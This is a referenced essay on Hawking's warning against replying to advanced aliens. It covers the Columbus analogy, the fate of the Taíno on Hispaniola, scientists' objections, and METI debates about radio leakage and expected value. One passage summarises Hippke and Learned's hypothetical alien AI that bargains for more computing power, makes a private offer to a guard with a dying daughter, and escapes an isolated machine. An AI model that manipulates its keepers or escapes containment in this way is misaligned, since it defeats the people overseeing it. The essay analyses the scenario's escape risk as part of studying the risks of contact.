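# Hawking's Columbus analogy: the warning against answering advanced aliens

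## What Hawking said about aliens, from 1996 to 2016

Stephen Hawking, a British theoretical physicist at Cambridge famous for his work on black holes, presented the Discovery Channel series *Into the Universe with Stephen Hawking*. In April 2010 he told its viewers that if aliens visit Earth, "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America", and he reminded them that the people already living there had fared badly. Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, reported the line for ABC News the day after the first broadcast. Hawking had warned before, and would warn again, that meeting a far more advanced civilisation could be a disaster for humanity, but this became the best-known version of the warning.

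The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) only looks and listens for signs of alien technology, mostly with radio telescopes. The astronomer Frank Drake ran the first modern search in 1960, as he recalls in Mirsky's transcript *Betting Lots of Quatloos on the Search for Alien Civilizations (Part 1)* (2015), and nobody has yet confirmed a signal. Messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), also called active SETI, means deliberately transmitting to possible aliens before anyone has detected any. Drake and Carl Sagan did this in 1974, with a coded message to a star cluster 25,000 light-years away (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year). A reply, by contrast, answers an alien signal that astronomers have confirmed.

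Leakage is radio, television and radar signals that escape into space without being aimed at anyone there. It began about a century ago, so the oldest broadcasts have crossed only a tiny part of the galaxy, which is 100,000 light-years wide. Skepticblog's *An alien ate Stephen Hawking* (2010) sums up the Fermi paradox as "Where are they?" The galaxy seems old and large enough for some civilisation to have spread across it, yet no one has seen any sign of one.

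### The versions side by side

The earliest version is in Hawking's public lecture *Life in the Universe*, dated 1996 on his website. Parts of the text may be older, since he says astronomers have "just observed" a comet hitting Jupiter, which happened in 1994. After the 2010 series, he returned to the subject in July 2015 at the launch of a SETI programme in London, where he answered questions that appear in Scientific American's *Betting Lots of Quatloos on the Search for Alien Civilizations, Part 2*. In 2016 he presented a short online film, *Stephen Hawking's Favorite Places*, which Wall covered for Space.com in *Stephen Hawking Is Still Afraid of Aliens*. Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. The website Curiosmos lists the book's short answers.

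| Year and occasion | Hawking's words | Situation he had in mind | Quoted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, lecture | Be "wary of answering back"; a meeting "might be a bit like the original inhabitants of America meeting Columbus" | Humans answer a signal | Hawking |
| 2010, television series | "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America" | Aliens come to Earth | Heussner |
| 2015, answer at a launch | Such encounters "have gone badly for the less advanced" | Aliens read a message from Earth | Scientific American |
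| 2016, online film | "we should be wary of answering back"; a meeting "could be like Native Americans encountering Columbus" | Humans answer a signal from the planet Gliese 832c | Wall |
| 2018, last book | "wary of answering back until we have developed a bit further" | Humans answer a signal | Curiosmos |

The last book repeats the advice of 1996 almost word for word. It also reuses other parts of the lecture. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the chapter on aliens treats the computer virus as a form of life, an example Hawking used in 1996.

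Hawking's famous sentence is about a visit, and taken alone it recommends nothing. Someone could agree with it and still think that no alien will ever come, or that human transmissions make no difference to whether they do. In the lecture, the film and the book, Hawking discusses a reply and does give advice. But he applies the Columbus comparison to "meeting" a civilisation, so it supports his advice only if a reply would bring aliens here or if radio contact is harmful in itself.

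Gliese 832c, Hawking's own example, is about 16 light-years away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?*. A reply from Earth would therefore take about 16 years to arrive, and a ship would need at least another 16 to get here.

Hawking's confidence also varied. In the lecture he said a meeting "might" be a bit like 1492, and in the film he said it "could" be like it. He said "would" only in 2010, when he was supposing that the aliens had already made the journey. It was sensible to be more confident in that case, because aliens who had crossed between stars would already have shown a large technical lead.

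In his 2015 answer, Hawking spoke of a civilisation reading "one of our messages", which makes this the version of his warning closest to METI. He said the readers could be billions of years ahead of humanity and might value humans no more than humans value bacteria. The danger therefore differs from that in his earlier versions, because such aliens could do great harm without wanting anything from Earth.

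### What viewers heard in 2010 and what the Sunday Times printed

Many of the 2010 quotations in circulation come from a newspaper preview, *Don't talk to aliens, warns Stephen Hawking* (Leake, 2010), published in the Sunday Times on 25 April, the day of the American premiere. The Columbus sentence is a little longer there, with an added "I think". Leake also quotes Hawking imagining aliens living in "massive ships" and calling trying to make contact "a little too risky". Leake does not say whether these words come from the script or from an interview.

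Other reports don't settle it. UPI (2010) placed the longer Columbus sentence in the programme, but Heussner and *Alien attack on earth is possible, says Stephen Hawking*, in Cambridge's student paper Varsity, both have the shorter one. Moskowitz's *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says* describes the ships from the episode, so they were on screen in some form. The evidence for "a little too risky" is weaker. AP's *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010) attributed to the documentary a warning about communicating with aliens, but it appeared on the same Sunday as Leake's report and may have drawn on the same material.

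"A little too risky" is the only 2010 phrase about seeking contact rather than receiving visitors. Leake opens with the stronger claim that humanity should be doing all it can to avoid any contact, but that is a paraphrase, and nothing he quotes goes that far. The broadcast lines, at least, were deliberate. Leake reports that Hawking and his producers spent three years on the series and that Hawking insisted on rewriting large chunks of the script.

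### The reasoning

Hawking gave two arguments that life may be common. In 2010 he pointed to 100 billion galaxies, each with hundreds of millions of stars, and said that "the numbers alone make thinking about aliens perfectly rational". Those numbers are weak evidence, because the chance of life starting on any one planet may be so small that life is rare even among so many. He made a better argument in the lecture, based on how early life appeared on Earth. Fossils date life here to about 3.5 billion years ago, perhaps 500 million years after the planet became cool enough for it. Life could have taken 7 billion years to appear and still left time for intelligent beings to evolve before the Sun's end, but it took only about a fourteenth of that time. Hawking reasoned that if life were very unlikely to start, it should have appeared late. This is still an inference from one planet, and he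 acknowledged in the same lecture that it might be wrong.

Hawking thought most alien life would be microbes or simple animals. He saw the danger in the few intelligent species, and he based this on human behaviour. In 1996 he said that killing or subjugating others and taking their food had helped people survive, and that these "aggressive impulses" remain although they could now destroy humanity. In 2010 he applied the same reasoning to aliens, saying that "we only have to look at ourselves" for an idea of how unpleasant other intelligent beings could be.

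Scientists who replied that spring disagreed about this step. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning* (2010), the biologist Blair Csuti agrees with Hawking because he thinks evolution would select for self-preserving behaviour anywhere. The physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi instead expects ethical development to accompany scientific development. The lecture partly supports his view, since Hawking supposed there that a race would probably colonise other stars if it first redesigned itself to reduce the risk of self-destruction. Such travellers would be tamer than intelligent life in general, at least towards one another. Hawking did not discuss how they would treat strangers.

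In the 2010 series, Hawking added a motive. Advanced aliens might have used up their home planet and become nomads, "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach". They would mine each new world for material to build more ships and move on. Their only limit would be the energy they could control, which might be a great deal. Hawking described millions of mirrors surrounding a star and sending its power to one point, perhaps providing enough energy to open a wormhole, a shortcut through space.

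The wormhole is hard to reconcile with the 1996 lecture, in which Hawking said that nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip to even the nearest star would take at least eight years. He did not think space warps would ever be possible, however intelligent life became. He argued that faster-than-light travel would also allow travel into the past, and that nobody has met any visitors from the future.

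In 1996 Hawking suggested crossing the distances between stars with machines built to last. On reaching a new star, they would land on a suitable planet, mine it, build more machines and send those on to further stars. He regarded such machines as a new form of life, which might eventually replace life based on DNA. They are a more plausible way for aliens to reach us than the nomads' ships, since they need neither a crew nor any new physics. Some of his critics also thought aliens were more likely to send machines. Skepticblog rejected the idea of nomads and thought an aggressive race was more likely to send self-replicating probes to destroy life across the galaxy. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, told Varsity that any visitor would be more likely to extend "a robotic arm" than a paw.

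Self-copying machines make the Fermi paradox harder to explain, however. Some planetary systems could have formed 5 billion years before Earth, so Hawking asked why the galaxy is "not crawling" with such things. He considered four answers: life may almost never start, it may start but seldom become intelligent, intelligent life may destroy itself, or other civilisations may exist and have overlooked us. He preferred the last. His warning depends on that preference, because the question of replying would never arise in an almost empty galaxy. If other civilisations have merely missed Earth, answering one of them could get Earth noticed.

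### Why he still wanted to listen

Hawking never opposed SETI. In the lecture he called it worth supporting and regretted that a project of that name had lost its funding. A telescope that only receives does not reveal where its owners live, so his support for listening was consistent with his distrust of answering.

He acted on this in July 2015 by appearing at the Royal Society in London beside Yuri Milner, a technology investor who had trained as a physicist. Milner was putting $100 million over ten years into Breakthrough Listen, a search covering the million nearest stars, the plane of the galaxy and a hundred nearby galaxies. "There is no bigger question," Hawking told the audience, according to Mirsky's transcript. Milner also announced Breakthrough Message that day, with $1 million in prizes for designing messages that would represent Earth, but said this was not a commitment to send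 them. *Stephen Hawking's Most Provocative Moments, From Evil Aliens to Black Hole Wagers* (Greshko, 2018) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny spacecraft to the Alpha Centauri system. Hawking's support for that plan fits his caution less well, because a probe arriving at another star would be evidence of whoever built it.

In both the 1996 and 2018 wordings, Hawking advised silence only "until" humans have developed "a bit further". He didn't specify how much further. Elsewhere in the lecture he predicted that people would learn within a century to modify both their intelligence and their aggression, so he may have meant wiser humans, stronger ones, or both.

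### Whether his opinion should count for more

The 2010 remark annoyed some researchers in the field. Hundreds of astrobiologists were gathering in Texas that week for their largest conference. Centauri Dreams' *Sail Technologies Go Interplanetary* (2010) noted with amusement that after four of them discussed how life appeared on Earth and how to look for it elsewhere, the reporters' first question was about Hawking's aliens. Jill Tarter, who directed SETI research at the SETI Institute, told Heussner that Hawking was brilliant but that she was "not quite sure that his opinion has any more authority" than hers or anyone else's.

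The astrobiologist Freeland makes the complaint at length in *The Dangers of Anti-Science*. He argues that Hawking's claim is opinion because nobody has devised a test for it, and that a famous scientist has a duty to distinguish opinion from science. Otherwise, he says, the public will conclude either that science knows what aliens intend or that it can only guess. He doubts that any astrobiologist at the conference would make pronouncements about the early universe as if Hawking's field did not exist.

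This is hard to dispute as a point about publicity. Hawking's remark made news because of who he was. He had no data on alien behaviour, but nobody else has any either. Ian O'Neill, a space producer at Discovery News, called Hawking one-sided and told Heussner there was "an equal chance of meeting a friendly race", but he had no more evidence for that figure than Hawking had for his pessimism. Brotherton (2010), an astronomer and science fiction writer who thought Hawking wrong, asked who could count as qualified when there is essentially no data. Tarter was even-handed about this, since she claimed no special authority for herself.

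The complaint also doesn't address Hawking's argument itself. Some of its steps, such as the limit on travel speed, lie within his own field. Others belong to biology, and Freeland's colleagues are better placed to judge those. Historians are the people to ask about the comparison with Columbus, which is a claim about what happened in the Americas after 1492 and why.

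## How far meeting aliens would resemble 1492

Hawking never spelled out the comparison with Columbus. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. One side is far more capable than the other.
2. The more capable side wants something the other has.
3. It arrives in person.
4. Its arrival does the other side great harm.

All four came true on Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, where Spain began settling the Americas. But the harm had several causes, and historians still disagree about how much each contributed. An alien visit could repeat some of those causes and not others.

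### What happened to the Taíno

Columbus reached Hispaniola, home of the Taíno people, in December 1492. His flagship ran aground, and he left some of his men in a hastily built fort. When he returned a year later with 17 ships and about 1,500 people, those men were all dead. The Taíno had killed most of them, according to Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*. The new settlers' doctor reported that a third of them fell ill within four or five days, and the chronicler Oviedo later wrote that half or more died in the first three years.

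The Spanish had come for wealth, above all gold, and they made the Taíno mine it and took food from their fields. In 1514 officials counted 25,303 natives under the control of 733 settlers. Only 1,592 of those natives were young children, which Cook takes as a sign of a population in crisis. Smallpox broke out in December 1518, and by January the friars governing the island reported that almost a third of the remaining natives had died.

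Nobody knows how many Taíno there were before Columbus arrived. Cook gives a range of modern estimates from 60,000 to over 8 million. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) used ancient DNA to estimate an "effective" population size of about 3,100 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together, with a range from 1,530 to 8,150. The estimate is based on the long stretches of DNA that people share, which are more common in small populations because people there have more recent ancestors in common. The effective size is that of an idealised population with the same amount of shared ancestry. The real number of people is usually three to ten times larger, so even the top of the range gives only about 80,000. Harvard Medical School, where some of the researchers worked, put the figure between 10,000 and 50,000.

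Those low numbers are hard to reconcile with the count of 1514, because they allow only a moderate decline over two decades in which eyewitnesses described mass death. The officials may have counted slaves the Spaniards had brought from other islands, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Fernandes and colleagues call the devastation "indisputable" whatever the starting figure. They also found that the Taíno did not vanish entirely, since about 6% of the ancestry of people in the Dominican Republic today, and about 14% in Puerto Rico, comes from the people who lived on the islands before Columbus.

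Historians also dispute the causes. Livi-Bacci (2006) argues in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* that new diseases alone cannot explain the collapse, since the Taíno were close to extinction before the first smallpox epidemic. He compares them with the Guaraní of Paraguay, who flourished despite repeated epidemics, and with Peru, where civil wars caused most of the damage in the first two decades of Spanish rule. Cook gives disease a larger role before 1518. He thinks sickness and hunger worsened each other from 1493 onwards, because sick people could not plant or harvest.

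Witnesses at a royal inquiry in 1517 disagreed along similar lines. The colonist Vázquez de Ayllón testified that most of the native women who had married Spaniards were dead, although they ate well and did no hard work, and that villages without mines were losing as many people as villages with them. His testimony points to disease, but he wanted to make the system of forced labour permanent, so he had reason to play down its effects. The Franciscan Pedro Mexia predicted that 20,000 Taíno would grow to 100,000 in twenty years if the Spaniards left them free, and would otherwise fall below 2,000. Newson, in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, adds the changes that colonists forced on native economies as a slower cause, alongside killing, enslavement and disease.

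### Which causes could carry over

Forced labour is the part of the Columbus story least likely to recur. The Spaniards needed Taíno workers because they had no other way to mine gold, and Taíno crops because their own supplies spoiled. Visitors who could cross between stars would surely have machines for such work, or would be machines themselves. The physicist Robert Ehrlich, who answered Hawking in 2010, expected "adaptable robots" that think like the beings who sent them.

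Two others, B. G. Sidharth and Chandra Wickramasinghe, thought the danger lay in microbes. "It was not advanced weaponry which destroyed the native civilizations, but disease," Sidharth wrote, in a reply excerpted in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*. If Livi-Bacci is right, this oversimplifies what happened to the Taíno. The argument also has a biological problem. Smallpox could pass from Spaniards to Taíno because both were human. A virus multiplies by using the machinery of the cell it enters. It has to fit that machinery closely, and most viruses cannot infect even most other species on Earth. Life that began separately might not use DNA at all, so its viruses probably could not multiply in cells here.

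That reply is stronger for viruses than for other microbes. A microbe that fed on organic matter or released a poison would not need such a close fit. The reply also depends on the two kinds of life being unrelated, but Wickramasinghe has long argued that comets spread life between planets. If he is right, alien microbes could be distant relatives of those on Earth. Infection could then run in both directions, as it did in the 1490s, when Spaniards fell ill from Hispaniola's water and probably carried syphilis home.

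Aliens could kill people, displace them and ruin the resources they live on, as the Spanish did, since none of this depends on shared biology or a need for workers. It does depend on the aliens being much stronger. The comparison with 1492 understates that danger, because the Taíno were able to destroy a Spanish garrison. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) notes that humans are extremely young compared with most stars and planets, so any other civilisation is almost certain to be millions of years older. It adds that the assumption that an older civilisation would be more technologically advanced comes from popular ideas about human progress. That is a fair caution about aliens in general, but any that travelled to Earth would have shown that their technology was more advanced than ours.

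### What aliens might want

In *Alien Invasion* (2010), the physicist Paul Davies raised several objections to Hawking's warning, the first about motive. He argued that a civilisation able to build starships could also study Earth from many light years away, and would have known about its resources for as long as it had such technology. If intelligent life is likely, as Hawking supposed, some civilisations arose very long ago, and at least one that wanted resources should have taken Earth millions of years ago, before there were people to resist.

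Davies uses the Fermi paradox to argue that humans are safe. The argument works well against the idea that advanced civilisations generally want planets like Earth, but it is weaker against the possibility of a single civilisation that has only recently begun to spread. It is also possible that no aliens have come because none exist, in which case humans are safe for a reason unrelated to what aliens want.

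Philip Yam made an economic version of the objection in Scientific American's *Alien horror*. Even if Mars had mahogany forests and oceans full of bluefin tuna, he wrote, it would be cheaper to farm both on Earth than to fetch them. He thought the best motive anyone could suggest was a place to live, but that even this was a poor one because Earth's living things would probably not suit visitors from elsewhere. Spanish settlers learned only after reaching Hispaniola that its gold would not meet their expectations, and they turned to sugar. On Davies's account, aliens could inspect Earth before setting out, which Columbus could not do with Hispaniola.

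The usual answer to why aliens would come is Blair Csuti's evolutionary case for self-interest. He concluded that visitors would put their own interests above those of "unsophisticated indigenous residents". That plausibly describes how they would behave in a conflict, but it does not explain why they would make the trip. The science fiction writer David Brin (2010), in *The Other Kind of Aliens*, comes closer to a motive. In his reading of Hawking, living things use resources to the limit of their ability, and aliens might want the solar system for some huge project. Human complaints would then be like an ant colony's complaints about a new parking lot. Like the indifferent aliens in Hawking's 2015 answer, these aliens could harm people who were simply in the way.

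Davies also suggested that aliens might act against humans to remove a threat, because humans might look like "dangerous warmongers" who could endanger their neighbours in centuries to come. His own point about timing does not rule this out, since humans have only recently become capable of worrying anyone beyond Earth. But an attack made out of fear belongs to the dark forest argument and has little to do with Columbus, because the Taíno were no danger to Spain.

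### Distance, and harm without a visit

Davies also objected that the nearest star is about 25 trillion miles away and that even optimists put the nearest civilisation at perhaps hundreds of light years. He therefore called the idea of star fleets invading Earth absurd and thought aliens would keep to radio.

This objection about distance is in tension with the one about resources. The fact that nobody has taken Earth is evidence of what aliens want only if travel between stars is feasible, and in that case distance protects Earth less. Davies can argue that one objection or the other must hold, but he cannot rely fully on both. Distance is also a much smaller obstacle for slow, durable machines of the kind Hawking described in 1996 than for crews.

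Contact by radio alone might still do harm. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that a malicious message would take far fewer resources to send than battleships. A short one could cause panic by announcing, truthfully or not, that the Sun will explode tomorrow. A longer one might demoralise its readers. Their main concern is a message too complex to study on paper. If the senders had compressed it, for example, people would have to run alien code on a computer to unpack it.

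Hippke and Learned imagine a message that offers a library in the form of an artificial intelligence. Officials run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The program offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power. It might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. News leaks, and part of the public demands the program's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the program has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out.

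If the chance of escape in each period is *p*, the chance that the program is still contained after *n* periods is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *p* at 1%, it is about 37% after 100 periods and under 1% after 500. But this assumes that *p* never falls much and that people keep the machine running. If officials destroyed the machine after ten periods, the total risk of escape would be about 10%. Hippke and Learned show that nobody can be certain of making such a message safe, but not that it would probably be dangerous. They think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives.

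*Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) takes a more measured view and looks for nearer dangers on Earth. Even without hostile senders, people might misread a harmless message, act on a wrong translation or run instructions they do not understand. Others have worried that governments would fight to control a signal. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that a message would be worth fighting over only if it contained physics new enough to produce a dominating weapon yet simple enough for people to understand quickly, which they consider unlikely. They compare a message that is too advanced to a textbook on nuclear weapons, which would have been useless to medieval scholars.

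If a message were harmful, Davies would have been wrong to find radio contact reassuring, but the comparison with 1492 would still fail because nobody would arrive. The danger would also come from listening, which Hawking supported, and keeping quiet would not protect us from a message already on its way.

### Whether an old civilisation would be peaceful

Davies's last objection was that a civilisation millions of years old would have overcome its aggression, perhaps by redesigning its own genes. He argued that a truly warlike species would have destroyed itself or already taken over the galaxy. Jill Tarter has similarly argued that a species must limit its population and cooperate to survive for long.

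The philosopher Jonathan Trerise also disagreed with Hawking in *Stephen Hawking, Morality, ETI, and How We've Evolved Past a Murderous Past* (2017), part of a symposium on whether to heed the warning. As the title suggests, Trerise appeals to humanity's moral progress, and he sees good reasons to think aliens would not intend to harm anyone on Earth. *What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality* (2010), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, sets out a similar argument in more detail. According to this argument, human moral thinking has improved a great deal since the start of the Industrial Revolution, even if behaviour has lagged behind. It follows that anyone who expects far more advanced beings to have the aims of conquistadors should also expect humans to be no better in five hundred years, which is very pessimistic.

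The same post describes three ways the argument could fail. Moral progress might make a civilisation lose interest in exploring space, so any aliens who did visit would be exceptions. A more advanced morality might permit, or even require, treatment that humans would find horrific. Or morality might be a product of human biology, with no equivalent elsewhere. The first possibility is the most serious for Davies and Trerise because it is compatible with nearly everything they say. Even if most old civilisations were gentle, the rare visitor could still be dangerous. Julian Savulescu, writing on the same blog, thought Hawking's fear was justified and argued that humans have a duty not to become such aliens themselves.

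A species at peace with itself may not be peaceful towards strangers, and even good intentions may not be enough to keep those strangers safe. In 1518 the friars who governed Hispaniola decided to free many Taíno from absentee masters and gather them into villages, partly to protect them. Smallpox arrived after the friars had settled people in about thirty villages.

### One episode for all of human contact

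Some critics object to using history here at all. Wright, an astronomer, and Oman-Reagan, an anthropologist, argue that hopeful and fearful predictions about aliens both rest on popularised versions of human history, which the anthropologist Kathryn Denning has described as already political and partial. People who picture space as somewhere to colonise find it easy to imagine aliens colonising Earth. The astronomer Michael Hart wrote in 1975 that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". Wright and Oman-Reagan observe that his "we" includes the colonisers and leaves out the people they colonised.

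This criticism also applies to Hawking's opponents. Davies expects every old civilisation to have outgrown aggression. He is relying on something close to the nineteenth-century theory that all societies progress along a single path from violent and primitive to advanced and enlightened, which the social sciences have since abandoned. He also treats each species as one civilisation with one character, an assumption that Wright and Oman-Reagan call the "monocultural fallacy".

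NASA sponsored workshops on the social effects of detecting aliens in 1991 and 1992. The resulting Billingham report, which Wright and colleagues quote, warns against relying on historical analogies, since no past event exactly matches a detection and many meetings between human societies have benefited both sides. The warning concerns how people would react to a signal, so it applies less directly to what visitors would do. A 2018 Breakthrough Listen workshop led to an issue of the *American Indian Culture and Research Journal* (volume 45, issue 1). Its contributors, writing from Indigenous studies, called for the humanities and social sciences to play a larger part in debates about SETI and space exploration.

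Cook says that the surviving documents from Hispaniola cover the Europeans' health far better than the Taíno's, so even the best-known case of contact is recorded mostly from one side. The familiar version also leaves out the destroyed Spanish garrison, the starving settlers and the Taíno descendants who still live there. Hispaniola is only one case, and the Guaraní, who met the same empire and its diseases, did well for a long time.

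If these critics are right, the comparison cannot show how likely a harmful visit is, because a single episode remembered for ending badly is not evidence of how often contact ends that way. It also cannot show what aliens would want. It still supports the narrower claim that when a much stronger group arrives and stays, the weaker one loses control over what happens to it, and its fate depends largely on how the newcomers choose to rule. Livi-Bacci's contrast between the Taíno and the Guaraní supports this for human societies. The claim would extend to any aliens who were much stronger than humans and had plans involving Earth, even if they were not greedy or cruel and shared no biology with us. But it applies only if they come, and distance remains the best reason to doubt that they will.

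## Using the warning against sending messages into space

Hawking's best-known sentence described aliens coming to Earth, and his advice was about answering a signal. Opponents of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) have applied both to people who transmit before anyone has detected a signal. Listening reveals nothing about us to aliens. A reply goes to a civilisation that astronomers already know exists, and they may have learned something about it from its signal. A METI message will probably reach nobody, but its senders know nothing about any civilisation that might receive it.

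### From a visit to a transmission

The objection to METI is much older than Hawking's television series. After Drake and Sagan sent their message from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974, the British radio astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, called for a ban on further attempts. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer who helped send the next three messages, recalls the protest in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* and calls the fear behind it "METI-phobia".

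The geographer Jared Diamond added the argument from history to the case against METI in 1999. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, quote his warning that aliens might kill, infect, conquer or enslave us, as humans have done when meeting unfamiliar peoples and apes. Diamond called the astronomers then preparing to transmit "naïve, even dangerous". Hawking later brought the comparison with human history to a far larger audience.

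In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, Billingham and Benford (2011) present Hawking as thinking it "might be unwise to transmit", cite the fate of the Caribbean peoples after Columbus, and call for a moratorium on METI until international meetings reach a consensus. This goes further than anything Hawking is known to have said on the programme. The appeal to Columbus is also odd coming from Billingham, who had edited the NASA workshop report that warned against relying on historical analogies.

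Billingham and Benford make a stronger argument without the Columbus analogy. SETI researchers had already accepted that nobody should answer a signal before international consultation, and Billingham and Benford thought consultation "even more important" when no signal has been detected. They also noted that NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 crew because nobody could rule out a biological hazard from the Moon. But the comparison with replies is less simple than they suggest. A reply has a recipient and a METI message probably has none, so a single reply is much more likely to have consequences. However, people deciding on a reply would have some evidence about the recipient.

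David Brin likewise demanded in 2010 that consultation come first. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he describes all of METI's critics as fervent supporters of funding for passive SETI. Hawking also supported such funding.

### Whether leakage has already given Earth away

METI's defenders usually answer that it is too late to hide. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) cites Seth Shostak's argument that concealing Earth's radio leakage would be prohibitively burdensome. Douglas Vakoch, who leads the group METI International, expects older civilisations to know about humanity already. Zaitsev accuses the critics of a double standard, because few people object to the American and Russian missile-warning radars that have transmitted day and night since the 1960s.

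How far away a receiver can pick up a signal depends on more than the transmitter's power. A dish that concentrates its power into a narrow beam reaches further, and so does a signal confined to a narrow band of frequencies, because less background noise competes with it. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, express the maximum range *r* as

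*r* ∝ √(*PG* / *Bν*)

where *P* is the power, *G* the gain (how tightly the dish focuses its beam), *B* the bandwidth and *ν* the frequency. They then estimated ranges for an alien receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre. They also estimated the volume of space each source covers, taking account of how much of the time it transmits.

| Source | Type | Range in light years | Volume covered (Arecibo radar = 1) |
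|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and television, broadband | Leakage | 0.03 | under 0.00000000001 |
| One television station's carrier wave | Leakage | 50 | 0.03 |
| US Air Force missile-warning radar | Leakage | 60,000 | 0.1 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | Leakage | 200,000 | 1 |
| Evpatoria dish in Crimea, narrow band | Used for METI | 20,000 | 0.0003 |
| Lone Signal project | METI | 1.5 | 0.0000000000006 |

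A carrier wave is the steady tone on which a station puts its programme. Aliens who detected one could tell that it was artificial without being able to watch the programme. The radar ranges show how far the signals could go before becoming too faint, but no radar signal has yet travelled even 100 light years, and each beam covers only a tiny patch of sky. Arecibo, the strongest source in the table, collapsed in 2020.

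On these figures, the messages sent so far have added little to what leakage reveals. In Evpatoria's case, this is mostly because it transmits only about a thousandth of the time. If it transmitted continuously, its volume would rise about a thousandfold, to roughly ten times that of the television station. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think METI projects fainter than the leakage should continue, because these add no real risk and may interest the public in science. They leave open whether anyone should send long, powerful signals.

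Lone Signal paid for this study and asked for its transmitter to be included. The finding that its messages were harmless suited the company in one way, but they were harmless because nobody could receive them. Their range was 1.5 light years, and the nearest star is 4.2 light years away.

Billingham and Benford found similar limits for Cosmic Call 1, which Zaitsev sent from Evpatoria in 1999 to stars between 32 and 70 light years away. A dish like the one that sent the message could read it only within about 3 light years, and a receiver on the scale of the planned Square Kilometre Array could read it within 19. They use this to show that METI's supporters overstate what their messages can achieve. However, a listener who collected the signal's energy for four hours, without trying to read it, could detect it at 108 light years with the ordinary dish and 648 with the larger receiver, and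 all the target stars are within both distances. Hostile aliens would not need to read a message to learn where it came from, so the limits on reading it are weaker evidence against danger than against successful conversation.

Aliens could find evidence of life on Earth without receiving a radio signal. Oxygen has been building up in the atmosphere for about 2.4 billion years, and a distant astronomer could detect it in the light the planet reflects. If Hawking's nomads wanted a living planet, that evidence would be enough for them. They would learn nothing about human technology from it, so it matters less if the danger is that aliens would see humans as a future threat.

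A more basic difficulty with the leakage defence is that METI seems pointless if every civilisation that could receive a message already knows about Earth. METI's supporters can answer that aliens may be waiting for a deliberate greeting before they respond, which Baum and colleagues consider possible. But then the senders can no longer argue that a message makes no difference. Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* makes the related point that aiming at a particular star shows an active interest in it, which leakage does not. The defence therefore addresses the fear that a message would reveal our location, but not the fear that it would provoke a response.

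### What a message could be worth

In 2017 METI International sent a message to Luyten's Star, 12.36 light years away. 21st Century Tech's *Will We Make Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the 21st Century?* reported plans to target as many as a million more stars. The 2017 message should arrive around 2030, and the earliest possible answer would reach Earth around 2042. If the message provoked a visit instead, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need over 120 years to get here. Luyten's Star is unusually close, whereas the 1974 message will take about 25,000 years to reach its target, so any consequences would fall on people who had no part in sending it.

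Haqq-Misra expresses the value of transmitting, *U*, as

*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that aliens detect the message, ⟨*M*⟩ is the expected value to humanity of their response, and *C* is the cost of sending the message. ⟨*M*⟩ is an average over all possible responses, good and bad, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is one in a million and *C* is 1. If ⟨*M*⟩ is +10,000,000, then *U* is 10 − 1 = +9, and the message is worth sending. If ⟨*M*⟩ is −10,000,000, then *U* is −10 − 1 = −11, and it is not. Changing the sign of ⟨*M*⟩ reverses the decision here, even though a response is extremely unlikely in both cases. In general, ⟨*M*⟩ must exceed *C*/*p*, here 1,000,000, to cover the cost.

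The formula also clarifies the argument about leakage. For someone deciding whether to transmit, *p* is the extra chance of detection that the message creates. If leakage has already alerted every possible listener, that extra chance is zero, so the message has no expected harm or benefit, only the cost of sending it.

Nobody knows whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative. Baum and colleagues list possible outcomes of contact without assigning them probabilities. Aliens might share scientific knowledge or advise humanity on avoiding catastrophes, and detecting them would by itself answer an old philosophical question. Contact could also be roughly neutral if the aliens were dull or demanded a lot of help. The harmful outcomes include deliberate attack and accidents, such as the release of an invasive species or a badly designed machine. Aliens who cared about other civilisations might also destroy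 humanity to protect them from its expansion.

The harmful part of their list is the longest, but they warn that this does not make harm likely. *Universal Biology Does Not Prescribe Planetary Isolationism* (Mariscal, 2017) describes a similar temptation in biology. When two populations meet, the result can be bad for one, for the other or for both, while only one outcome is good for both. Counting these kinds of outcome does not show how often each occurs, even though the count makes caution look sensible.

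However, even a small chance of disaster can make ⟨*M*⟩ negative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 contacts in 100 would gain us 1,000 and the other would lose us 1,000,000. Then ⟨*M*⟩ is 990 − 10,000 = −9,010. A defender of METI therefore cannot show that a message is worth sending just by showing that most aliens would be friendly, because the size of the worst losses also matters.

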